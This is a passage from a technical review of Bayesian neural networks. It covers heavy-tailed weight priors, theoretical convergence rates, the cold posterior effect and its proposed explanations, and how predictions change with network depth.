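| Prior | Density, up to a constant | Chance of a weight beyond ±5 | Chance of a weight beyond ±50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-w^2/2}$ | 0.00006% | about $10^{-545}$ |
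| Laplace | $e^{-\lvert w\rvert}$ | 0.67% | $2\times10^{-22}$ |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | $(1+w^2/3)^{-2}$ | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| Cauchy | $(1+w^2)^{-1}$ | 12.6% | 1.3% |

Part of the difference at 5 arises because the priors have different standard deviations, 1.41 for the Laplace with scale 1 and 1.73 for the Student-t. The probability that a weight lies more than five standard deviations from the mean is 0.08 per cent under the Laplace and 0.3 per cent under the Student-t. The Cauchy can't be compared this way because its variance is infinite.

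Large weights require less evidence under a prior with heavier tails. Moving a weight from 0 to 10 lowers the log prior density by 50 under the Gaussian, 10 under the Laplace, 7.1 under the Student-t and 4.6 under the Cauchy. The log-likelihood must rise by more than that for the larger value to have the higher posterior density.

### Trained weights as a guide

One reason to try these priors is that trained networks often contain a few unusually large weights. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained networks by ordinary gradient descent, with no prior or weight decay. In a three-layer fully connected network for handwritten digits, the trained weights had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. A small convolutional network gave a similar result.

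In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the weight distributions had heavy tails near the input but were almost Gaussian in later layers. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small patches of an image, which requires a few large weights and many near zero. They also found that neighbouring weights within a convolutional filter were positively correlated, especially in later layers.

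Trained weights are imperfect evidence about a good prior. Gradient descent can produce heavy tails, so the heavy tails seen in trained weights may partly reflect the optimiser. Pooling Gaussian weights with different variances also gives a heavy-tailed histogram, even if a Gaussian prior would suit each weight.

### Large weights in wide networks

Heavy tails also change what happens as a network widens. If a layer of $M$ hidden units feeds one output through Gaussian weights of scale $1/\sqrt M$, the weights' sum has a standard deviation of 1, and the largest weight is typically about 0.11 with 1,000 units and 0.005 with a million. Each unit's contribution vanishes as the width goes to infinity, which is why the infinitely wide network cannot learn features.

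In a layer of $M$ units, Cauchy weights need a scale of $1/M$ to keep their sum at scale 1. The largest weight then typically has a magnitude of about 0.92, however large $M$ is. A few units therefore keep a visible effect, and the data can still change what those units respond to. Neal's early work covered this case, in which the infinite-width limit is a heavy-tailed process instead of a Gaussian one.

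This advantage requires infinite variance. Independent Laplace weights, and independent Student-t weights with more than two degrees of freedom, have finite variance, so the central limit theorem still applies and the network converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows.

### Heavy tails from Gaussian weights

In a network of finite width, even Gaussian weights produce heavy-tailed units after the first layer. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved that a unit $U_\ell$ in hidden layer $\ell$ satisfies

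$$P(|U_\ell|\ge u)\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^{2/\ell}}{K}\right)$$

for some constant $K$, and that the exponent $2/\ell$ is the best possible. The first layer has Gaussian tails, the second has exponential tails like the Laplace distribution, and later layers have heavier ones. The result holds for ReLU and similar activations, in fully connected and convolutional networks. It does not apply to tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded.

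The tails grow because each layer multiplies random outputs by new random weights. A product of $\ell$ Gaussians reaches a large value $u$ most easily when every factor is about $u^{1/\ell}$, which has probability roughly $\exp(-\ell u^{2/\ell}/2)$. The product of two standard Gaussians has variance 1, but it exceeds 5 in absolute value about 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.00006 per cent for a single standard Gaussian.

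Vladimirova and colleagues confirmed the pattern by drawing 100,000 sets of weights for a 100-layer network. Their theorem is consistent with the Gaussian limit because it describes extreme values at a fixed width, and widening the network makes the non-Gaussian extremes rarer. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived the exact non-Gaussian distribution of the output for a single input in a class of finite networks. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) extends the tail analysis to other weight priors and finds that the units' tails depend on the weights' tails.

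In the deep linear networks described earlier, the units have heavy tails because a random scale multiplies the whole function. These tails do not let a few hidden units stand out from the rest, so heavy-tailed units are not a substitute for heavy-tailed weights.

### A near-optimal learning rate

Heavy-tailed weights can also remove the need to match a network's size to the problem. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, proved this for regression under the following assumptions:

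- The data are $n$ independent pairs $(X_i,Y_i)$, with $Y_i=f_0(X_i)$ plus Gaussian noise.
- The unknown function $f_0$ is a composition of simpler functions. The $i$-th has smoothness $\beta_i$, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and each of its outputs depends on at most $t_i$ variables.
- The network has ReLU units, about $(\log n)^{1+\delta}$ hidden layers for a fixed $\delta>0$, and about $\sqrt n$ units per layer.
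- Each weight is $\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ has a Cauchy, Student-t or similar distribution and $\sigma=\exp(-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)})$. Laplace tails are too light.
- The likelihood is raised to a power between 0 and 1, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on functions whose distance from $f_0$ is at most a constant times

$$\phi_n=\max_i\left(\frac{(\log n)^\gamma}{n}\right)^{\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},$$

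where $\gamma$ is a constant and $\beta_i^*$ equals $\beta_i$, reduced if later functions in the composition have smoothness below 1. Apart from the logarithms, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this kind. The version for root mean squared distance also requires a known bound on the size of $f_0$.

For an unstructured function of ten variables with smoothness 2, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/7}$, so halving it takes 128 times as much data. If the function is instead a composition of functions of two variables, each with smoothness 2, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as much. The network and prior are the same in both cases. In earlier theory, this adaptation came from a prior on the network's width or on which weights are zero, so the width or the set of zero weights also had to be inferred.

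The tiny scale $\sigma$ keeps unnecessary weights negligible, while the heavy tails allow useful weights to be large. With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.1$, the network has 12 hidden layers of 100 units and more than 110,000 weights, and $\sigma$ is about $4\times10^{-58}$. At a weight of 1, the log prior density is about $-133$ for a Cauchy of that scale but below $-10^{114}$ for a Gaussian. The proof requires the prior probability of networks close to $f_0$ to be at least about $e^{-Cn\phi_n^2}$, for some constant $C$. The Cauchy satisfies this condition because a good approximation to $f_0$ needs few enough large weights.

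The theorem covers only networks whose depth grows slowly with the amount of data. Small errors in the weights can multiply from layer to layer, so the proof requires exponentially greater precision in each weight as depth increases. Castillo and Egels leave much deeper networks to future work.

They also prove a version for the ordinary posterior, but it uses an unusual prior for the noise variance, whose shape depends on $n$. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives the same expression as down-weighting the data, so this version relies on much the same technique. They conjecture that the ordinary posterior has the same rate without this prior.

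All these results describe the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for such a network. Castillo and Egels ran no simulations, and expect MCMC to become intractable for very large networks. Their variational theorem is closer to practice. It shows that the best mean-field approximation has the same rate if each weight's distribution is a shifted and rescaled copy of the prior, which leaves only two numbers to fit per weight. The theorem requires a prior with finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy but allows a Student-t with more than two degrees of freedom.

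This contrasts with the earlier theorem, for Gaussian priors and an odd activation function, that wide mean-field networks ignore the data. But the variational theorem assumes the optimiser finds the best approximation, and it guarantees an accurate function rather than accurate uncertainty.

### From Gaussian to heavier tails

*Leveraging tails for adaptation* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2026) later examined how the rate changes between Gaussian and very heavy tails, using densities proportional to $\exp(-|x|^p/p)$. Setting $p=2$ gives a Gaussian, $p=1$ gives a Laplace distribution, and smaller values of $p$ give heavier tails.

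They began with functions written as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as cosines. If the prior assumes smoothness $\alpha$ but the true smoothness $\beta$ is lower, the error shrinks like

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1+p(\alpha-\beta))}.$$

With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/5}$ for a Gaussian prior and $n^{-1/4}$ for a Laplace prior, and it approaches the optimal $n^{-1/3}$ as $p$ falls to zero. They also proved that the rate cannot be improved for $p\le1$, so the advantage of heavier tails over the Laplace prior does not depend on the method of proof.

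They then proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of about $n$ units adapts to any smoothness up to 2 if $p=2/\log n$. They informally compared this prior to a Gaussian network with $\log n$ layers, since Vladimirova and colleagues' bound has the exponent $2/\ell$. In the theorem, the one-layer network's incoming weights and biases are fixed, so its output is linear in the random weights and has none of the products of weights that make deep posteriors difficult.

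The next table gives errors from their simulations with about $\sqrt n$ hidden units, averaged over 100 data sets. Each error is the distance between the true function and the average prediction. The "automatic" scale depends only on $n$, while the "informed" scale also uses the function's true smoothness.

| Tails of the weight prior | Automatic scale, $n=400$ | Automatic scale, $n=4{,}000$ | Informed scale, $n=4{,}000$ |
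|---|---|---|---|
| $p=2$ (Gaussian) | 0.857 | 0.902 | 0.211 |
| $p=1$ (Laplace-like) | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.108 |
| $p=1/2$ | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| $p=1/4$ | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

The automatic scale shrinks as the data set grows, which explains why ten times as much data did not help the Gaussian prior. Much of the advantage of heavy tails here is therefore that they tolerate a scale that is too small. The heavier-tailed priors also needed smaller sampling steps, and Agapiou and colleagues ran those chains for proportionally more iterations.

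### Comparisons on real data

It is less clear whether such differences survive in practice. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the details of a prior matter at all when large data sets and approximate inference weaken its influence.

Fortuin and colleagues tested priors based on patterns they found in trained weights. They used stochastic-gradient MCMC with cyclical step sizes and ran five chains for each setting. In fully connected networks, Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower error and better log-likelihood than Gaussian priors at $T=1$ on handwritten digits and clothing images. These heavy-tailed priors also removed the cold posterior effect in those networks. They improved calibration on the clothing images but worsened it on the digits. The ranking of the priors stayed the same with two to four layers and with prior variances four times larger or smaller.

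Heavy tails did not help convolutional networks, even though the trained convolutional weights were also heavy-tailed. A Gaussian prior that correlates nearby weights in a filter worked better. It gives adjacent weights a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners of a 3×3 filter a correlation of 0.06. In the 20-layer residual network, the correlated prior helped only a little near $T=1$ and more at low temperatures. The chains also mixed less well in that network than in most of the smaller ones.

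On nine regression data sets, no prior was best overall. This is weak evidence that the priors are equivalent, because the chains had clearly not converged ($\hat R$ was between 1.5 and 2.5).

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to compare three priors on the film-review network, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They ran one chain per prior and drew 80 samples from each.

| Prior | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
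|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | −0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | −0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | −0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior did slightly better on all three measures, but the experiment ran one chain per prior, so the variation between runs is unknown. The logistic prior's tails are also only exponential, with a 0.02 per cent chance of a weight more than five standard deviations from the mean. The experiment supports the view that modest changes to the prior's shape matter little, but does not test a Student-t or Cauchy prior.

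Cheng and colleagues tested both, along with Gaussian and Laplace priors. They used small convolutional networks for images of digits and clothing, and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. They ran two forms of mean-field inference, the Laplace approximation (only for the priors its software supported), and particle methods, which train several networks together while pushing their weights or predictions apart.

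For a given inference method and data set, the results for different priors largely overlapped at every temperature. The choice of inference method made a much larger difference. Mean-field inference was consistently the least accurate, while particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training.

### Do the results conflict?

The two studies' findings agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues did not test fully connected networks, where Fortuin and colleagues had found the clearest benefit from heavy tails. For the small convolutional networks that both groups studied, Fortuin and colleagues also found little difference between priors at $T=1$.

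The inference method probably explains some of the remaining difference. Mean-field inference with Gaussian factors gives every weight a light-tailed distribution, whatever the prior. Fortuin and colleagues also found that the prior made little difference when they repeated their residual-network experiments with mean-field inference. In the 2021 HMC comparison, stochastic-gradient samplers matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field inference did. The sampling results are therefore better evidence about the exact posterior, while Cheng and colleagues' results are more useful to someone planning to use one of the methods they tested.

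Fixed prior settings are a further limitation, because a prior's tails matter only for weights well beyond its scale. With a scale of 1, the slope of the log prior pulls a weight of 0.1 towards zero with strength 0.1 under a Gaussian and about 0.2 under a Cauchy. A Gaussian with half the variance would also give 0.2. At a weight of 5, the strength is 5 under the original Gaussian and 0.38 under the Cauchy. If most trained weights are smaller than the chosen scale, replacing the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed prior has much the same effect as changing the Gaussian's variance.

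Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's settings fixed to isolate the effect of its family, and they caution that other priors or settings might matter more. Fortuin and colleagues varied the variance only by a factor of four in each direction. Castillo and Egels's theorem relies on a scale so small that every useful weight lies far out in the tail. None of these experiments on real data tested such a prior.

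## How predictions change as Bayesian networks get deeper

Most of the experiments described so far keep the network fixed and vary the prior or the inference method, while a smaller number vary the number of layers. Results from this second group are hard to interpret because adding layers simultaneously changes the model, its prior and the difficulty of the computation.

### One to six layers on a small problem

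In *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, Sheinkman and Wade trained networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 units each. They used 500 noisy observations of $x^2\sin(10x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, and tested the networks on another 100. At each depth, they compared ReLU with sigmoid units, Gaussian with Student-t priors (5 degrees of freedom), and the No-U-Turn Sampler with mean-field inference.

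Going from one layer to six raised the number of weights 35-fold, from 61 to 2,161. Sampling time rose more than 15-fold with ReLU units and more than 30-fold with sigmoid units. Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the sampler needed smaller steps for the sigmoid networks.

Despite the extra computation, the sampler's predictions got worse as layers were added to networks with ReLU units, under both priors, and did not improve in those with sigmoid units. In deeper networks, mean-field inference mostly gave lower errors and better coverage (the share of cases that fall inside the model's 95 per cent intervals). The two exceptions were at five layers, where predictions got much worse for ReLU units with Student-t priors and for sigmoid units with Gaussian priors.

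Sheinkman and Wade also tested predictions outside the range of the training inputs. Deep mean-field ReLU networks were almost as accurate there as the sampled ones and gave more reliable intervals.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the sampler struggled to explore a posterior with many peaks. Alternatively, the exact posterior of the deeper model may predict worse. Error and coverage cannot distinguish these explanations, because both can lead to the same predictions.

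Two of the priors give some reason to suspect the model. The weights after the first layer have a prior variance of 4 divided by the number of incoming units, which is twice He scaling, so each ReLU layer doubles the variance of the signal. For a standardised input of 1, the prior variance of the output rises from 1.25 with one Gaussian layer to about 8 with six. The prior for the noise level also lies far below the true level. As a result, even an exact posterior would tend to fit the noise and give narrow intervals, and a deeper network may be more able to do so.

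Mean-field inference uses the same model, but it can overestimate predictive variance near the data. Its better coverage may therefore come from an approximation error that offsets a fault in the model.

### Better predictions from a colder posterior

Wenzel and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Stochastic-gradient MCMC at $T=1$ gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly once the temperature fell below 0.1, and at $T=0.0001$ the averaged predictions were still better than the single network's. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperature was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

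A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. If the model were right and inference were exact, neither change should improve predictions on average. The cold posterior effect therefore points to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the inference.

Wenzel and colleagues also tested plain, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, first adding layers at a fixed width of 128 units, then widening networks with three layers. The best temperature fell in both cases. The first result is the most direct evidence that the effect grows with depth.

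The prior may have caused this trend. Every weight had a prior variance of 1 at every width. For ReLU units, the recursion given earlier implies that each additional layer of 128 units would multiply the output variance by 64. Cooling also shrinks the prior, and at $T=1/64$ each layer would leave the variance unchanged. Lower temperatures may therefore have helped partly by correcting a badly scaled prior, whose effects compound with depth. Repeating the experiment with the prior variance divided by the width would test this.

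Poor scaling cannot be the whole explanation for the residual network, where the effect persisted at every prior variance they tried.

### Is the sampler to blame?

To test the sampler, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from networks drawn from the prior. The model is then correct, so $T=1$ must predict best on average, and any benefit from cooling would have to come from errors in the inference. In networks with one to three layers of ten units, their sampler closely matched HMC, and both predicted best at $T=1$.

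They ran further checks on the larger networks. Cooling helped at every batch size from 32 to 256, so mini-batch noise alone could not explain the effect. The sampler's momentum also had the correct theoretical distribution at each temperature. They concluded that the inference was accurate enough to rule out the sampler as the cause.

These checks are weaker evidence about the deep network than about the small ones. The momentum should have the same distribution wherever the chain is, so a chain confined to one region can still pass the momentum check. The comparison with HMC checks the posterior more directly, but only in very small networks.

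Inference error can produce a cold posterior effect, as Odgers and colleagues showed for mean-field linear regression. In networks trained without data augmentation, Cheng and colleagues found the pronounced effect for mean-field inference described earlier, but mixed results for the Laplace approximation. Particle methods that push networks' weights apart were fairly stable across temperatures, while those that push their predictions apart were slightly more sensitive to temperature. The inference method therefore partly explains some results, but the sampling experiments need a separate explanation.

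### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained the residual network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs. Izmailov and colleagues reran the experiment with the same inference code and found no cold posterior effect once they turned this augmentation off. Changing the normalisation method made little difference.

The two groups even disagree about one of the original experiments. Wenzel and colleagues tested a modified residual network without augmentation or batch normalisation and reported that the effect remained, though they called the result slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues read the same results as showing that $T=1$ was nearly optimal.

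Augmentation cannot explain the film-review result, since that model did not use it. When Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same architecture, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tested. They used a prior variance of $1/40$, whereas the earlier experiment used 1 and averaged only seven sampled networks. The prior, the sampler and the number of samples could all have contributed to the difference in results.

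Augmentation causes trouble because the usual code averages the log-likelihood over altered copies of an image. Suppose a two-class network gives the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one copy, and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives each class a score of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$. The scores sum to 0.6, so they are not a probability distribution over the labels.

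Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the model properly. One version averages the probabilities over the copies before taking the logarithm:

$$\log p(y\mid x,w)=\log\,\mathbb E_{x'}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big].$$

In the example, each class now gets 0.5. A second version averages the network's outputs before applying softmax. With random augmentation, both likelihoods can only be estimated, so the team used eight copies per image to get a close lower bound. They also ran tests with a fixed set of eight transformations, which let them calculate the likelihood exactly.

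On a 20-layer residual network, the cold posterior effect remained in three of the four combinations. Only averaging outputs over the fixed set removed it, and that combination gave the worst predictions. Averaging probabilities over random copies at $T=0.001$ gave the best results. Without augmentation there was almost no effect, as in the earlier work.

Making the likelihood valid is therefore not enough to remove the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues argue that the model with augmentation is probably closer to the truth, because it predicts better. On that view, the absence of the effect without augmentation is only weak evidence about which model is right. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a model can predict better and still have a badly specified likelihood.

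### Labels that are cleaner than the model expects

A likelihood can be valid and still assume too much noise in the labels. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that the way people build image data sets causes this problem. If a data set includes an image only when $S$ independent labellers agree, the probability that they all choose label $y$ is

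$$p(y\mid x,w)^S.$$

Suppose one weight setting gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.90. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first setting is 1.1 with one label and 2.6 with ten labellers who agree. Ordinary inference counts only one label, so it underweights the evidence from each image. Raising the likelihood to the power $S$ corrects this. The result resembles a cold posterior, except that the prior is unchanged.

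The theory predicts that cooling should help less when labels are noisy, and Aitchison's experiments support this. But Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that people who curate real data sets often allow some disagreement between labellers, so the exact power $S$ is an idealisation.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, reach a similar conclusion without modelling how people chose the images. They consider the class probabilities for one training image and temporarily ignore the prior on the weights. Starting from a uniform distribution over those probabilities, one observed label gives the correct class an average probability of $2/(C+1)$ for $C$ classes. With ten classes, that is only 18 per cent. Raising the likelihood to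 the power $1/T$ gives

$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T},$$

which is 55 per cent at $T=0.1$ and 92 per cent at $T=0.01$. The prior on the weights changes these numbers in a real network, but the calculation shows why the standard likelihood may not express strong confidence in a clean label.

Kapoor and colleagues say that data augmentation makes the problem worse by softening the likelihood further. If the code averages the log-likelihood over $K$ augmented copies, each copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation. They replaced the standard likelihood with a Dirichlet-based one that has an explicit setting for label noise. At $T=1$, this likelihood matched or outperformed cooling, even with augmentation.

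This is compatible with the experiments of Nabarro and colleagues, whose likelihoods fixed the mathematical fault in augmentation but did not account for the labels being unusually reliable. Still, matching the performance of a cold posterior does not prove that label noise caused the original problem, because a more confident likelihood could also compensate for a poor prior.

### What remains disputed

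As of late 2026, there is good evidence that data augmentation makes the cold posterior effect much stronger in sampled residual networks on CIFAR-10, and that mean-field inference can cause the effect without augmentation. Researchers still disagree about whether the exact posterior of a well-specified deep network would need cooling. Arbel and colleagues consider the effect only partly explained.

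The cold posterior effect may have several causes acting together. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) derives conditions under which data augmentation strengthens the effect, in particular when the altered examples carry extra information about how the data arose. Counting those examples more heavily then improves a posterior that gave them too little weight. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures also help in Bayesian deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, where curated image labels cannot be the cause.

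Kapoor and colleagues question whether the effect should cause alarm. Every realistic model is wrong in some respect, so they see no reason to expect $T=1$ to be exactly optimal. This makes a small benefit from cooling unsurprising, but it does not explain why some networks work best at $T=0.01$ or lower.

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that temperature hardly affects predictions at moderate sample sizes, but under assumptions that Bayesian neural networks never meet. General statistical theory therefore does not settle how temperature affects these networks' predictions either.

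### A theoretical case for depth

In deep linear networks, exact mathematics can isolate the effect of extra layers. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa) studies networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, one output and no noise. The prior variance of each weight is 1 divided by the number of incoming units. The network computes $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$, where the vector $\theta$ is the product of all the weight matrices. Under the prior, the expected squared length of $\theta$ is 1.

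Each of the $P$ training examples has $N_0>P$ features. The data fix the part of $\theta$ in the span of the training inputs and leave the rest free. If the training inputs are typical, the fixed part contains about $P/N_0$ of the squared length of $\theta$, so dividing the fixed part's squared length by $P/N_0$ gives an estimate, $\nu$, of the total.

A model with no hidden layers cannot use this estimate. Its weights are independent, so it keeps the prior variance in every direction that the data leave free. In a deep network, the data can correct the shared random scale described earlier. When depth, width and the number of examples are all large, but width is much larger than the other two, the result depends on

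$$\lambda=\frac{LP}{N}.$$

In directions that the data leave free, the predictive variance is $\nu/(1+t)$ times its prior value, where $t$ solves

$$(1+t)\,e^{\lambda t}=\nu .$$

Suppose there are 2,000 inputs, 1,000 training examples and 10,000 units in each layer. If the fixed part of $\theta$ has a squared length of 5, then $\nu=10$, ten times its expected value under the prior.

| Hidden layers | $\lambda$ | $t$ | Variance relative to the prior |
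|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | 8.3 |
| Limit of large $\lambda$ | ∞ | 0 | 10 |

As the network gets deeper, its scale moves from the prior's value toward the value estimated from the data. The logarithm of the squared scale has a prior variance of about $2L/N$, which grows with depth, while an estimate of it from $P$ examples has a variance of about $2/P$. The ratio of the first variance to the second is $\lambda$, so at a fixed $\nu$, doubling the depth has the same effect as doubling the amount of data.

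The evidence also rises with $\lambda$. In the example, the log evidence is about 650 higher with 100 layers than with 10, so Bayesian model comparison would strongly favor the deeper network.

Extra layers improve only the uncertainty estimates, as in the earlier result for nearly noise-free data. A shallower network can match this if the user tunes its prior. With ten hidden layers, raising the weight variance by 23 per cent in every layer would be enough. If $\nu$ were 1, the prior's scale would already be right and extra layers would bring no benefit.

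The assumptions also exclude many ordinary problems. CIFAR-10, for example, violates the requirement that $P<N_0$ because it has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 input values per image. The theory describes the exact posterior and does not establish whether a sampler could find it.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to the activation function

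$$\phi(a)=a+\frac{\psi}{3L}a^3,$$

where $\psi$ controls the strength of the non-linearity. With 100 layers and $\psi=1$, a unit turns an input of 1 into 1.0033. Each layer is nearly linear, but the small changes add up over the whole network. A fixed tanh function would instead shrink the signal towards zero when depth is comparable to width.

When $LP/N$ is small, it again controls how far the network departs from a fixed kernel and adapts to the data. In linear networks with mildly noisy labels, increasing $LP/N$ also reduces the prediction error. These results are derived with a physicist's level of rigour rather than fully proved. They include only the first correction for finite width, still require fewer examples than input dimensions, and do not cover an ordinary deep ReLU network.

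### Letting the data choose the depth

Another approach treats the number of layers as unknown. Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, attach a shared output layer to every depth of a network. One pass through the layers then produces a prediction for each possible depth $d$. With the weights $w$ fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(d\mid D,w)\propto p(d)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,d,w).$$

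The model averages the predictions using these probabilities. Training learns the weights and the distribution over depth together by maximising an ELBO. The sum over depths is finite, so computing it needs no sampling.

The method treats only the depth as random and gives each weight a single value, so it avoids computing the difficult posterior over weights. On a large data set, it may also leave little uncertainty about depth. For example, if six layers beat five by an average of 0.005 in log-likelihood per example over 1,000 examples, equal prior odds become about 148 to 1 in favour of six.

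In *Variational Inference for Infinitely Deep Neural Networks*, Nazaret and Blei (2022) remove the upper limit on depth, so the user does not have to choose one. Their approximate posterior covers a finite range of depths, which can grow or shrink during training. Layers beyond the range do not affect the predictions, so their approximate distribution can equal the prior and add nothing to the ELBO's penalty. The result still depends on how well training fits the layers within the range.

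### How deep the tests have gone

The table lists some of the deepest networks on which researchers have tested each inference method and prior. It leaves out language models in which only a small share of the weights is random. Most checks concern predictions. The only long HMC reference run for a deep residual network used a network with 20 layers.

| Method or prior | Deep network tested | What researchers checked |
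|---|---|---|
| HMC with full-data gradients | 20-layer residual network | Agreement among three chains, which was good for most predictions but poor for some weights (Izmailov and colleagues) |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 20-layer residual network | Predictions against HMC, with the same preferred class on up to 92.7% of images (Izmailov and colleagues) |
| Mean-field variational inference | 110-layer residual network | Accuracy and calibration (Shen and colleagues); comparison with HMC only at 20 layers |
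| Gaussian fitted to weights late in training (SWAG) | 152-layer residual network | Accuracy and calibration (Farquhar and colleagues) |
| Global inducing points in every layer | Small residual network on CIFAR-10 | ELBO and predictions (Ober and Aitchison) |
| Laplace approximation | 18-layer residual network | Predictions at several temperatures (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Random weights in only part of the network | 28-layer residual network | Predictions (Sharma and colleagues) |
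| Independent Gaussian prior | 110-layer residual network | Predictions under mean-field inference; HMC reference only at 20 layers |
| Prior matched to a Gaussian process | 20-layer residual network | Predictions; sampler compared with HMC only at two hidden layers (Tran and colleagues) |
| Horseshoe prior | Six convolutional layers | Predictions and number of filters kept, with a reduced KL penalty (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel) |
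| Student-t and Cauchy priors | 18-layer residual network | Predictions under approximate inference (Cheng and colleagues) |
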